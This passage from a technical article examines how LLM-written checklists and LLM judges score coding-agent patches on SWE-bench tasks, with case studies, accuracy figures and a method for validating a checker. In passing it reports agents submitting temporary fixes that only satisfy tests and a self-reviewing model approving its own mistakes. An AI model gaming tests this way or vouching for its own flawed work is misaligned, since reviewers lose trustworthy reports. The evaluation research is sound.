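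The patch also adds filters to two files. The filters are meant to remove the default sort fields, but they remove nothing for the records in the test because they compare field names with a different kind of object.

The patch passes the main test for this task because that test uses only a default sort order. It also passes the benchmark's tests for existing behaviour. However, the checklist includes a must-have item that explicit `order_by()` calls still contribute to the grouping, and the judge correctly marks it as unmet. To confirm the verdict, a reviewer could build a grouped query with an explicit sort field and compare the database commands that Django produces before and after the patch.

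The patch scored 0.083, compared with 0.958 for the developers' fix. In points, that is 2 out of 24 against 23 out of 24. Most of this gap has little to do with the regression:

| Items that the patch failed | Total weight | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit sorting still contributes to the grouping | 3 | A real regression |
| Two items that describe the developers' mechanism | 6 | Over-specified |
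| Three items about default sort fields | 7 | A verdict of "met" would be defensible |
| Two items that restrict where the patch makes changes | 5 | The patch did edit a second file |
| The patch adds a test | 1 | The developers' fix fails this item too |

One of the three items about default sort fields requires Django to leave those fields out of the grouping. The main test checks this, and the patch had passed that test. The judge had not seen the test result, which was direct evidence against its verdict.

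Correcting the list raises the patch's score from 0.083 to 0.5. Removing the two over-specified items leaves 18 points, and the patch gets 9 of them if the three disputed items count as met. The developers' fix would get 17, or about 0.94. The patch still fails the must-have item about explicit sorting, so a team that blocks on must-haves would reject it under either score. The failed item also identifies the behaviour the author agent would need to restore.

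### How often failed items raise substantive concerns

Raghavendra and colleagues audited 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified to examine how often a checklist finds something the tests missed. They compared test results with checklist scores, counting a score of at least 0.7 as acceptance, and had GPT-5 label the checklist items behind each result as high or low utility. A high-utility item raised a meaningful point consistent with the task. GPT-5 judged correct behaviour by the task description, the developers' fix and the official tests.

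| Result for the patch | High utility | Low utility |
|---|---|---|
| The tests and checklist agreed | 78% | 22% |
| The tests passed, but the checklist score was below 0.7 | 54% | 46% |

The disagreements matter most because tests alone would have accepted those patches. Just over half of the failed items involved a substantive concern, most often that the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. Other substantive concerns included temporary fixes that only satisfy the tests, changes in the wrong part of the code, unrelated edits and damage to interfaces that other programs use. The remaining 46% were the low-value items described earlier.

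The researchers created the categories by inspecting patches and checklist failures, but GPT-5 assigned the labels. GPT-5 had also judged the patches, at a lower reasoning setting, so the audit may repeat some of the judge's mistakes. A "high utility" label doesn't mean that anyone ran the patch and reproduced the fault. The 54% is therefore best read as the share of failed items that GPT-5 considered worth taking seriously.

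The percentages also count items, not patches, so they don't mean that 54% of the low-scoring patches were wrong. A bad patch may fail one important item and many unhelpful ones. The patch for django-14122 failed nine items, and failing the one about explicit sorting would be enough on its own to reject it.

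## Errors a checklist misses

The checklist for django-14122 exposed a regression because its writer had thought of explicit sorting and the judge read that part of the patch correctly. A checklist can miss a fault when its writer doesn't think of the relevant case, when the judge misreads the patch, when the ticket never asked for the right behaviour, or when the fault appears only in conditions that nobody tried.

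| Where the miss arises | How it shows | What else would find it |
|---|---|---|
| The task is wrong or silent | The patch meets every item, but the requester or a user objects to the result | A trial by the requester, a security review |
| The list is incomplete | A later bug concerns something no item mentions | A second list that someone writes independently |
| The judge misreads the code | Equivalent patches get different verdicts, or the cited lines don't support the verdict | Running the code, a second reader |
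| The code doesn't run | The patch scores well but fails to build or import | A syntax check, then a build |
| The fault needs particular conditions | The patch works in tests and fails in use | Load and concurrency tests, a gradual release |

### The task is wrong or silent

Suppose users complain that a list of records loads slowly, and someone turns the complaint into the paging ticket. If a slow permission check causes the delay, a patch can meet every item about pages and cursors while users wait as long as before. No judge can notice this by comparing the patch with the ticket, but the requester can by checking whether the list loads faster.

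An issue can also be accurate but incomplete. Gerek and colleagues describe sympy-18199, an issue about a mathematical function that left zero out of its results. The developers also fixed problems that weren't in the issue, and the tests check for those too. A patch that fixes only the reported problem can therefore meet every checklist item derived from the issue and still fail the tests.

In django-16667, a date field crashed when someone entered an enormous number. Thirteen of the 15 submitted patches caught the error and returned the fallback text that Django already used for other invalid dates. The tests require the text "0-0-0", which appears nowhere in the issue, and no submission passed them. Nine of the patches had a perfect checklist score. The tests are arguably too strict here, but if another program depended on "0-0-0", someone could have learned this only by asking the requester.

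Tickets are especially likely to omit security requirements. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked coding agents to build 186 features that human developers had first written with a vulnerability and later repaired. The agents received no security guidance, and their solutions were given both functional and security tests. With the best combination, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% of the solutions worked but only 11.8% were also secure, so about four in five working solutions contained a vulnerability. A current agent may do better on ordinary work, since the model dates from 2025 and developers had previously got every task wrong. Naming the relevant type of weakness in the request made the code more secure but lowered functional correctness by 7 percentage points.

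A checklist writer who receives the same request as the agent has to infer the same unstated requirements. Inspecting the repository may not help. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) warns that agents can introduce new vulnerabilities by following a vulnerable pattern in existing code. A writer who mistakes that pattern for a project convention might even add a checklist item that requires it.

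A security scanner looks for known weaknesses whatever the task is, though someone has to sort through its warnings. In *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025), three scanners raised almost 1,400 alerts on patches from OpenHands, a coding agent. At least two scanners agreed on 195 vulnerabilities, and manual inspection confirmed 44. Ten of those would let an attacker run system commands. For code that handles logins, payments or private files, a team should combine a scanner with standing security items on the checklist and a reviewer who knows how people might attack the system.

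### The list is incomplete

Reviewing a generated list is a poor way to find missing items, because a reviewer can check whether each listed item is clear, correct and necessary but can't check a requirement that was left out. If the paging list has no item about the export, a patch that breaks the export can still score 1.0, even when every item and every verdict is correct. The formula divides by the total weight of the items on the list, not the weight of everything the task requires, so failing an omitted requirement doesn't lower the score.

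Gerek and colleagues treat a checklist as a sample of the requirements that a maintainer familiar with the repository would set. Nobody has written down the full set for any of their 500 tasks, so they couldn't count what their lists left out. Their other measurements don't count omissions either. Judging the same patch repeatedly shows whether the verdicts are stable, and scoring the developers' fixes shows whether correct patches can meet the existing items. When a patch scores highly but fails its tests, the cause may be an omission, a wrong verdict, or a test that checks for something the task doesn't require. To measure omissions directly, the researchers would need experts to identify the requirements without relying on the generated list.

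For a few important tasks, a team can have two people list the requirements independently, then use the overlap to estimate roughly how many both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. If one person finds 10 requirements, the other finds 8, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 6, or about 13. The two lists contain 12 different requirements, so at least one is probably still missing.

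This estimate assumes that the two people notice requirements independently. In practice, both tend to find the obvious ones and overlook the same obscure ones, so the true total is probably higher. Two lists from the same model are even less independent.

Omissions are easier to find after a bug turns up in merged code, because the team can look for the checklist item that should have caught it. If no such item exists and the requirement was clear from the ticket or the repository, the checklist writer missed it. If the patch passed a relevant item, the problem is with the judge or the evidence.

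### The judge misreads the code

The clearest published example of a judge's error comes from django-10914, a task to set default permissions for uploaded files. The fix changes the value of one setting from `None` to `0o644`, which lets the owner edit a file and everyone else read it. Four of the patches that Gerek and colleagues scored make only this change. Three of them scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24 on the same checklist.

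The whole difference comes from four items, worth 11 of the 21 available points, that depend only on the changed line. Two require that uploads get the new permissions whichever way Django saves them, and the other two require that a site can still choose its own permissions or turn the feature off. The judge marked all four as met for three of the patches and as unmet for the other.

Eight more patches make the same effective change but also add documentation, tests or a stray file. The judge passed all four items on five of the 12 patches and failed all four on the other seven. This is probably because the code that applies the setting is in a file these patches don't touch, so the judge had to guess how it works, and that guess decided all four verdicts. Agreement between several items may therefore be much weaker confirmation than it seems, because the items can all depend on the same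 misreading.

This mistake counted against correct patches, but a diff can also make a wrong patch look right. Another submission replaced an unrelated debugging option near the top of the same settings file with the new line. A later line still set the permissions to `None`, so the new value never took effect. The diff shows the requested setting with the requested value, but loading the settings and printing the value would expose the fault in seconds.

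Running the judge several times won't expose a mistake it makes every time. For a must-have item, it is better to have the judge cite the code that applies the setting, or to run that code.

### The code doesn't run

The Astropy patch mentioned earlier, which Python couldn't import, scored 0.943. The issue, astropy-8707, asked for two methods in the astronomy library to accept raw bytes as well as text, and the patch added the conversion to both. It also edited two other files and left a fragment of a method definition, `**kwargs):`, on its own line in one of them. When the benchmark tried to load that file, Python reported an indentation error and the tests couldn't start.

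The checklist's runtime items required the two methods to convert bytes before treating them as text, and its integrity items covered the methods' public interfaces and the existing tests. The judge marked all of these as met. No item required the edited files to be valid Python, and the judge didn't take the malformed line into account even though it was in the diff.

A syntax check would have been enough because Python parses a whole file before it runs any of it. One syntax error anywhere in the file stops the import. A parser can find the error without Astropy's dependencies, its test data or a working installation.

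A checklist can miss syntax and build errors, but normal CI usually includes a syntax check and a build that would catch them. These errors are mainly a risk for teams that use checklist scores alone, for example to choose among patches in a repository they can't build.

### The fault needs particular conditions

Some faults escape even when the code runs and the judge reads it correctly. GitLab describes an infrastructure company that runs several specialised AI reviewers in its CI system. The company still considers subtle concurrency bugs, effects across systems and architectural judgment to be weak spots. The paging task could go wrong in several such ways:

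| Condition | Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrency | Someone deletes a record during the export, and the export skips another one | A test that deletes a record between pages |
| Production data | The cursor relies on timestamps, and many old records share the same one | A trial on a copy of the real data |
| Load | Later pages take longer to fetch, and the export runs out of time | A load test with a realistic number of records |
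| Other services | A mobile app in another repository still expects the full list | A contract test, which checks the format that two systems have agreed on |
| Later changes | Someone changes the sort order, and saved cursors point to the wrong place | A permanent test in CI |

A short test run can miss the concurrency fault. Suppose there are three records, A, B and C, and the page size is two. The export reads A and B and receives a cursor that means "continue from the third record". If a user deletes A before the export requests the next page, C becomes the second record and there is no third, so the export finishes without C. A test with the same three records would pass every time if they didn't change during the export.

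A checklist item can help the judge catch such a fault by naming the condition under which it appears. Given the item "Deleting one record during the export doesn't cause it to skip another", the judge knows what to look for in the code and what to try in a test. This only works if the writer thinks of the condition and the judge can recreate it. It can fail when the fault depends on code in another repository, like the translation plug-in in the editor example, or on a change that hasn't been made yet.

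For these faults, a team needs checks that continue after the merge. It can release the change to a few users first, compare the number of exported records with the number in the database, and keep a quick way to undo the release.

### What surfaces after the merge

Several recent studies have followed agent-written changes after projects accepted them. They show which faults get past projects' existing checks, but none tested a task-derived checklist, so they don't show how many of those faults such a checklist would also miss.

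Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later pull requests that fixed a fault in a merged one, using popular open-source projects and agent pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Two people labelled a sample of possible fixes, and a model judge labelled the rest. Of the 4,505 agent pull requests that they could follow for 30 days, 4.5% had a confirmed fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of having one were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests as for human ones, although the uncertainty is wide (1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week. The method can't count faults that nobody noticed within the month, or fixes that changed only other files.

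*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. Later commits changed or removed agent-written and human-written lines at similar rates overall, but made corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, to agent-written lines at a 49% higher rate. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones. A security scanner also reported 1.51 times as many serious findings per line in agents' commits as in humans'. Projects that merged more pull requests without review changed agent-written code more often relative to human-written code, though this doesn't prove that the missing reviews were the cause.

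Some evidence suggests that the problem isn't common to all agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Projects reverted those from OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human ones, and those from Devin, a more autonomous agent, about 1.3 times as often. The other three agents didn't differ clearly from humans. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, found that the result for corrective changes depends on how researchers classify the reason for a change. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels (a kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), while language models reached about 0.7. Xia and Miller used rules first and a model for unclear cases, and reported a kappa of 0.94 on 100 commits. It is safer to conclude that some faults survive merging than to rely on an exact gap between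 agents and humans.

Running tests alongside the checklist catches some of the errors it misses, but not all. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, inserted bugs into code and measured how many the tests caught. The benchmark's task tests caught 77% and the agents' own tests caught 68%. Another 5% were caught only by the agents' tests, so using both would catch about 82%. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* found that SWE-bench's validation overlooked test files that the developers' fix hadn't modified, which inflated the agents' results. A team should run its full test suite before merging, because a regression may appear far from the changed code.

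Maintainability problems are easy to miss for a different reason. A good checklist leaves out style complaints that don't affect behaviour, but code can behave correctly and still be hard to maintain. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) found frequent repeated text values and overly complex functions in merged bug fixes written by agents. In the study by METR, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 agent-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They rejected some for not solving the problem or for breaking other code, and others only for code quality. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on quality.

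Linters can flag repetition and complexity, but someone who knows the project has to judge whether a change fits its design. Unneeded code is also difficult to remove automatically. Goel and colleagues tried reverting parts of a patch and rerunning the tests available to the agent. This method found 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the code it removed was needed, and 11% of the trimmed patches no longer solved the task.

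### Correct patches that fail

A checklist can also reject a patch that should pass. In django-16667, one must-have item requires the existing fallback text. The fix that Django's developers merged returns "0-0-0" instead, so it fails that item and scores 0.77. A team that rejected any patch failing a must-have item would have rejected this fix.

Items about where to make a change seem particularly prone to this. Raghavendra and colleagues found that their file-change items could be more prescriptive than the developers' own fixes. Gerek and colleagues tried to prevent this, but merged fixes still scored lowest on that axis, averaging 0.75 compared with 0.88 for integrity. Human reviewers are inconsistent too. METR's maintainers accepted only about 68% of 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged.

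The cost to a team depends on how often the author agent is right. Suppose a gate rejects 10% of correct patches and 60% of wrong ones, and a developer spends 20 minutes on each false reject. These figures are invented, but they show what happens to 100 patches as the agent improves:

| | 80 patches are correct | 95 patches are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches rejected | 8 | 9.5 |
| Wrong patches rejected | 12 | 3 |
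| Share of rejections that are mistakes | 40% | 76% |
| Time spent on false rejects | 2 hours 40 minutes | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| That time per wrong patch caught | 13 minutes | 63 minutes |

The gate is equally accurate in both columns, but with the better agent most of its rejections are mistakes. If developers stop taking its rejections seriously, some of the wrong patches it catches will get through. An hour may still be worth spending to stop a patch that would lose data, but not to stop one that misplaces a label.

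A false reject can also damage the code if it goes straight back to the author agent. If the agent is told that its correct one-line change to Django's permissions failed four items, it may rewrite the upload code to satisfy them. The repair instructions should therefore let the agent dispute an item with evidence, and a person should settle the dispute before the code is changed again.

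## How accurate the verdicts are, and how to measure your own

The rejection rates in that example, 10% of correct patches and 60% of wrong ones, were illustrative. Two studies have measured how well checklist scores agree with test results. Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether the scores can be used to pick a good patch from a group, and Gerek and colleagues tested whether correct patches score higher than wrong ones. Neither team tested a merge gate or measured how often the verdict on a single item is right.

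Both groups also work for companies in this business, Scale AI and Faros AI, so they stand to gain if the method does well. Gerek and colleagues published their checklists and verdicts, so others can at least recompute the results.

### Choosing the best of 16 patches

The full results of the best-of-16 experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues include an "oracle" that uses the test results to pick a passing patch whenever there is one, so no selection method can do better.

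| Method | Issues resolved, Qwen3-32B patches | Issues resolved, Qwen3-Coder patches |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| The patch most similar to the other 15 | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Generated tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to the agent's own fix | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| General reading without a checklist | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Oracle | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The checklist did best on both sets of patches, but it beat a general reading by only 3.5 and 4.0 percentage points. The oracle row gives the share of issues for which the model produced at least one passing patch. For Qwen3-32B this was 51.4%, and the checklist chose a passing patch for 40.6% of all issues, or 79% of those that had one. For Qwen3-Coder, it chose a passing patch for 83% of the issues that had one. Choosing at random would have given 44% for Qwen3-32B and 60% for Qwen3-Coder.

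These results don't show that the chosen patch is good enough to merge. For 48.6% of the issues, all 16 of Qwen3-32B's patches failed, but the method still picked one. A merge gate would have to reject every patch in such a group, which is harder than ranking them.

The choice of judge made little difference. The selected Qwen3-Coder patches resolved 52.6% of issues with GPT-5-mini as the judge and 55.0% with GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, each with a margin of about 2.2 points. Changing the model that wrote the checklists moved the result by roughly 10 points, as described earlier, so a limited budget is better spent on that model than on the judge.

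### Why the two AUROC figures are not comparable

Raghavendra and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.886, and Gerek and colleagues report 0.826. The two groups compared different pairs of patches, so the higher figure doesn't mean that Scale AI's checklists are better.

Scale AI's figure pools the Qwen3-32B patches from all the tasks. A pair can therefore consist of a correct patch for one task and a wrong patch for another. Gerek and colleagues compared correct and wrong patches only within the same task, then averaged the results over the tasks. An invented case with two tasks shows how far the two measures can diverge:

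| Task | Correct patches | Wrong patches | Score of every patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 1 | 9 | 0.4 |

Within each task, every patch has the same score, so the scores don't separate correct patches from wrong ones and the AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the tasks gives 10 correct and 10 wrong patches, or 100 pairs. The correct patch scores higher in 81 pairs, ties in 18 and scores lower in one. Counting each tie as half, the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, but only because patches for the easy task score higher than patches for the hard one.

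Pooling can also lower the figure. If one task has a much stricter checklist than another, its correct patches may score below the other task's wrong ones. Nobody has published a breakdown showing pooling's net effect on the 0.886.

The within-task figure matters when choosing among several patches for one task. The pooled figure is closer to what a team needs if it applies the same minimum score to every task, because scores must then mean roughly the same thing from one task to the next.

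Scale AI's group also reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.722. This measure reflects how many of the high-scoring patches are correct. Random scores would give about 0.23, because about 23% of these patches passed.

### Results for fifteen coding systems

Gerek and colleagues used patches that fifteen coding systems had submitted to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard between June 2024 and December 2025. The weakest system resolved 25.2% of the tasks it attempted and the strongest 79.2%. After removing the eight patches that were too long to judge, they had 7,291 patches with known test results.

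Across the 400 of 500 tasks that had both passing and failing patches, the mean within-task AUROC was 0.826, with a 95% interval from 0.805 to 0.847. In 109 of those tasks, the scores ranked every passing patch above every failing one, while in 35 they did no better than guessing, or worse. The average was 0.868 for Django's tasks and 0.765 for Matplotlib's. It was 0.578 for Requests, a library for sending web requests, but that figure is uncertain because it comes from only eight tasks. A team can't assume that its repository will resemble the average, especially if it isn't written in Python or if its changes are much larger than the median of seven lines.

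Two features of the study could have inflated the result. Gerek and colleagues tuned their prompt on 85 of the tasks, but the AUROC was lower on those than on the other tasks (0.760 against 0.838), so tuning doesn't explain the result. The model that wrote the checklists may also have seen the developers' fixes in training. To check this, Gerek and colleagues divided the passing patches by how closely the code resembled the developers' fix. The AUROC was 0.872 for similar patches and 0.763 for the others. Memory of the fixes therefore can't account for the whole result, but the checklists were noticeably worse at recognising passing patches that differed from the developers' fix.

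Over all the tasks together, passing patches scored 0.836 on average and failing ones 0.513. The two groups overlap:

- 645 failing patches, or 17.9%, scored at or above the passing average.
- 289 passing patches, or 7.8%, scored at or below the failing average.

### How many accepted patches are wrong

A team that merges patches mostly needs to know what share of the accepted ones are wrong. This depends on the checker and also on how often the author agent is right. If c is the share of patches that are correct, a the share of correct patches that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong patches that it accepts, then

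Share of accepted patches that are wrong = (1 − c)f / ((1 − c)f + ca)

Suppose a team accepts every patch that scores at least 0.836. Then f is 0.179. Gerek and colleagues don't report a for this line, but the median passing patch scored 0.885, so at least half of the correct patches get through. Using a = 0.5 gives the largest possible share of wrong patches. For 1,000 patches, the calculation looks like this:

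| | 500 patches are correct | 800 patches are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches accepted | 90 | 36 |
| Correct patches accepted, at least | 250 | 400 |
| Wrong share of accepted patches, at most | 90/340 = 26% | 36/436 = 8% |
| Wrong share without any check | 50% | 20% |

The true shares of wrong patches may be smaller. The line accepts at most about 92% of correct patches, because 7.8% of passing patches scored 0.513 or lower. If it accepts 92%, the shares would be 16% and 5%.

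On these figures, the check cuts the share of wrong patches by at least 47% with the first agent and 58% with the second. With the better agent, it stops 164 wrong patches but may also reject as many as 400 correct ones.

### Why strong agents are harder to check

The 17.9% rate is an average over fifteen systems, and it probably doesn't hold for the strongest ones. Passing patches scored an average of 0.480 higher than failing ones for the weakest system, but only 0.062 higher for the strongest, an agent from Sonar that used Claude Opus 4.5. Passing patches averaged at least 0.766 for every system, so the strongest system's failing patches averaged at least 0.70.

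This could undo the benefit in the example. Suppose the agent gets 80% of its 1,000 patches right, and half of the correct patches and half of the wrong ones score 0.836 or more. The team then accepts 400 correct patches and 100 wrong ones, so 20% of the accepted patches are wrong, the same as without the check. The study doesn't report how many of the strongest system's failing patches scored that high, so the real share could be higher or lower.

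There are at least three possible reasons for the small gap:

- **Near misses.** Stronger agents fail by less. Among the weakest system's failures, 3.8% passed some of the tests for the new behaviour, or passed them all but broke something else. For the strongest system the share was 29.8%. A patch that does most of the job should get a fairly high score.
- **Faulty tests.** The strongest system submitted a patch for every task and failed 104. No system solved 65 of those tasks, and for some of them the tests may be at fault.
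- **Missed defects.** The judge may overlook the subtler mistakes that strong agents make.

The study can't separate these causes. Its newest patches date from December 2025, and coding models have improved since then, so a team using a current agent should treat the table above as optimistic until it has its own figures.

Requiring a patch to pass every must-have item might work better than setting a minimum score, because a patch that is almost correct may fail only one item and still reach the minimum. Neither study reports how often requiring every must-have item accepts wrong patches or rejects correct ones.

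### How much the scores change on a second try

Gerek and colleagues took 100 tasks and four patches for each, then measured how much the scores changed when they repeated each stage of the method:

| Stage repeated | Typical change in a patch's score (standard deviation) | Tasks where all four patches kept the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Judging, five times with the same list | 0.020 | 63 of 100, over all five runs |
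| Writing the list, three times | 0.081 | 33 to 37 of 100, between any two lists |

The judge was fairly consistent. Of the 400 patches, 275 received exactly the same score all five times, and 4.8% of the verdicts on individual items varied. Rewriting the checklist affected scores far more. A patch that scores 0.80 is less than half a standard deviation below a threshold of 0.836, so a new checklist could easily lift it above the threshold.

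For an important patch, a team could write three lists, at a total cost of about $0.75, and average the scores. If the lists vary independently, the standard deviation falls to 0.081/√3, or about 0.047. Averaging doesn't help with mistakes that all three lists share.

A consistent judge can still be wrong. When Gerek and colleagues gave the judge more reasoning effort, it used about ten times as many output tokens (the units in which models produce text) and became less consistent, with 6.9% of item verdicts varying. Its average scores also moved by more than 0.10 for 107 of the 400 patches. The experiment doesn't show which setting was more accurate, but it does show that a team can't keep its old acceptance threshold after changing the judge's settings.

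### When the tests are wrong

All of these accuracy figures treat the benchmark's tests as the truth, but OpenAI has found many of those tests to be faulty. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) recommended that developers stop relying on the benchmark. OpenAI had audited the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that models often failed, and found faults in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Because OpenAI chose difficult tasks, that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but even if all the other tasks were perfect, about 16% of the 500 would be faulty.

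Gerek and colleagues cite pylint-4551 as an example from the audit. The issue is a request to show Python's type hints in diagrams of a program's structure. The tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, which doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that draws the diagrams correctly can fail because it has no function of that name.

OpenAI had suggested SWE-bench Pro, which has larger and more varied tasks, as a replacement, but in July 2026 it published an audit that found problems there too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, not to define a standard that every valid solution could meet.

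A faulty test can make a checklist look less accurate than it is. In django-16667, the 13 patches that returned Django's existing fallback text instead of "0-0-0" all failed the tests but scored at least 0.909 on the checklist. They count among the 645 failing patches with high scores, although the checklist's verdict on them is arguably right. The task doesn't affect the AUROC of 0.826, because it had no passing patches to compare with the failing ones.

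Tests can also be too lenient. The patch for django-14122, for example, passes them despite a regression, so its low checklist score counts as a checklist error. The true rates of false accepts and false rejects could therefore be higher or lower than the published ones. Gerek and colleagues also tuned their prompt on test results, so the prompt may have picked up some of the tests' faults.

### Comparing the judge with people

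Human judgment avoids some of these problems, though people disagree with one another. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* measured its judge against the consensus of human raters. The conditions were favourable. Developers had revised the checklists and, as Gerek and colleagues point out, the model that wrote them had seen the correct fix, which doesn't exist yet for a live task. A team without these advantages can expect lower accuracy.

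*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark from real requests to coding agents and compared its judge with people on 56 pieces of finished work. Every piece was graded 0, 1 or 2 on the same 11 qualities, including whether it meets the request and whether it runs, rather than on a checklist derived from the task. Two experienced developers graded the work independently. A third person reviewed their grades and reasons, inspected the work and set the reference grade. The judge could read the code and run the program. It graded everything three times, and the researchers used the rounded average.

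The table compares the judge and the first two developers with the reference. Kappa again corrects for agreement by chance.

| Measure | Judge | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on whether the grade is 0 or higher | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Kappa for the exact grade, averaged by importance | 0.173 | 0.542 |
| Kappa for meeting the request | 0.188 | 0.532 |
| Kappa for running correctly | 0.287 | 0.762 |
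| Kappa for architecture | 0.387 | 0.397 |

In the top row, the judge scores as well as a person, but a high percentage is easy to reach when nearly all the work is usable. If 52 of 56 programs are usable, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 93% of the time but has a kappa of 0. The remaining rows show that the judge was much worse than the developers at choosing the exact grade, except for architecture.

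The comparison favours the developers somewhat, because the third person had seen their grades before setting the reference. Comparing the judge's grades directly with the developers' avoids this bias. The two developers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.341, while the judge agreed with them at 0.144. The researchers conclude that the judge can replace part of the human grading, but that people should still review judgments that depend on context.

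METR asked maintainers the broader question of whether they would merge the patch. They maintain scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR reports that the share of patches they would merge was, on average, 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of test-passing patches, depending on the model.

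The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged, so METR adjusted the agents' acceptance rates upwards by dividing them by 0.68. For example, if the maintainers accepted 34% of an agent's test-passing patches, the adjusted rate would be 50%.

A checker could therefore agree perfectly with the tests and still accept many patches that a maintainer would refuse. METR didn't score the patches against checklists, so its results don't show whether a low checklist score predicts a refusal. A team can find out by comparing checklist scores with its own reviewers' decisions.

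### Testing a checker on your own code

The published figures come from other people's code, mostly small fixes, and from models that a team may not be using. A team can get more relevant figures by running the check on its own past changes and on deliberately broken patches. No study has evaluated this exact procedure, but it uses methods from the experiments above.

1. **Fix the setup.** Record the checklist prompt, the writer model, the judge, its settings and the rule for accepting a patch. Changing any of these creates a different checker, which needs a new test.
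2. **Collect past changes.** Choose perhaps 50 recent tasks that resemble the agent's future work. Include patches that reviewers rejected and merged patches that later needed a fix, as well as successful ones. Recent private changes are best, because the models are unlikely to have seen them in training.
3. **Replay each task.** Restore the repository to its state before the change and remove the version history, so the checklist writer can't look up the answer. Use the ticket as it stood before coding began, because people often add details of the solution afterwards.
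4. **Label the patches.** Have two people decide independently whether each patch was correct, without seeing the checklist's verdicts. They can use test results, review comments and later bug reports. A third person should settle disagreements, and the team should record how often they occurred. If reviewers disagree on a fifth of the patches, nobody can expect the checker to match them on 95%.
5. **Plant known defects.** Copy a correct patch, introduce one fault and run the code to confirm that the fault is real. The seven kinds of error described earlier, such as broken callers and weakened tests, are a good starting point. The checklist writer must not see the faulty patch or know what kind of fault to expect.
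6. **Add correct alternatives.** Rewrite some correct patches so that they do the same thing in another way, for example in a different file. These show whether the list demands a particular solution.
7. **Run the checker and sort the errors.** Count false accepts for each kind of fault and false rejects for each kind of correct patch.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Kind of patch | Number tested | Accepted | Errors |
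|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, as merged | 40 | 34 | 6 false rejects (15%) |
| Correct, rewritten | 20 | 13 | 7 false rejects (35%) |
| Partial fix | 15 | 3 | 3 false accepts (20%) |
| Broken caller | 15 | 8 | 8 false accepts (53%) |
| Weakened test | 15 | 1 | 1 false accept (7%) |

Overall, this checker accepts 12 of the 45 faulty patches (27%), but it is much worse at catching faults that involve callers. It also often wrongly rejects rewritten patches, which suggests that some checklist items are over-specified.

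The team should then trace each error to its cause. If the list omits a caller, the checklist writer needs better instructions for inspecting the repository. If the list includes the caller but the judge wrongly passes that item, running the code may help. A false reject can come from a bad item, a wrong verdict, or a wrong label, so someone should look at the patch again before changing the prompt.

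Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If the checker catches all 15 planted faults of one kind, its true miss rate could still be about 18%, because a checker that misses 18% of faults has a 5% chance of catching 15 in a row (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). If it catches all of 60 faults, that upper limit falls to about 5%. It therefore makes sense to plant more examples of the most damaging kinds of fault.

The mix of planted faults won't match the mistakes the author agent makes. To estimate how many accepted patches will be wrong, the team should weight each miss rate by how often that kind of fault appears in a sample of the agent's recent work. This gives f for the formula above, and the replayed correct patches give the value of a.

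Running the same patches through normal CI and a general AI review also shows what the checklist adds. If CI already catches 14 of the 15 weakened tests, a checklist that catches the same 14 adds nothing there, despite its low miss rate. The checklist's value depends on how many faults only it finds, weighed against how many correct patches only it rejects.

If the team changes the prompt in response to the errors, it should measure the new version on tasks it set aside, since a prompt can improve on the examples used to revise it without improving on others. Once the checker is in use, someone should also review a random sample of the patches it accepts, because developers will complain about false rejects, but a false accept may go unnoticed until a user finds the bug.

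## When the same agent or model does the checking

Even a judge tested on past changes can mislead a team if it is too similar to the agent that wrote the patch. Often the same model does both jobs, as when a developer ends a session by asking the agent whether its patch meets the checklist, or when a second copy of the model reads the patch. GitLab warns that a reviewer with the author's assumptions tends to find the same things plausible and miss the same edge cases, so its approval is weak evidence that the patch is correct.

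The author agent and the judge can share the conversation that produced the patch, the model, the interpretation of the task (including the checklist), and the tools and environment that produce the evidence. The paging task shows how each can let one mistake through both stages:

| What they share | How one mistake passes both stages | What separation costs |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The agent searches one folder and concludes that nothing else uses the listing function. It later relies on that conclusion to pass the item about the export | Reading the code again in a new session |
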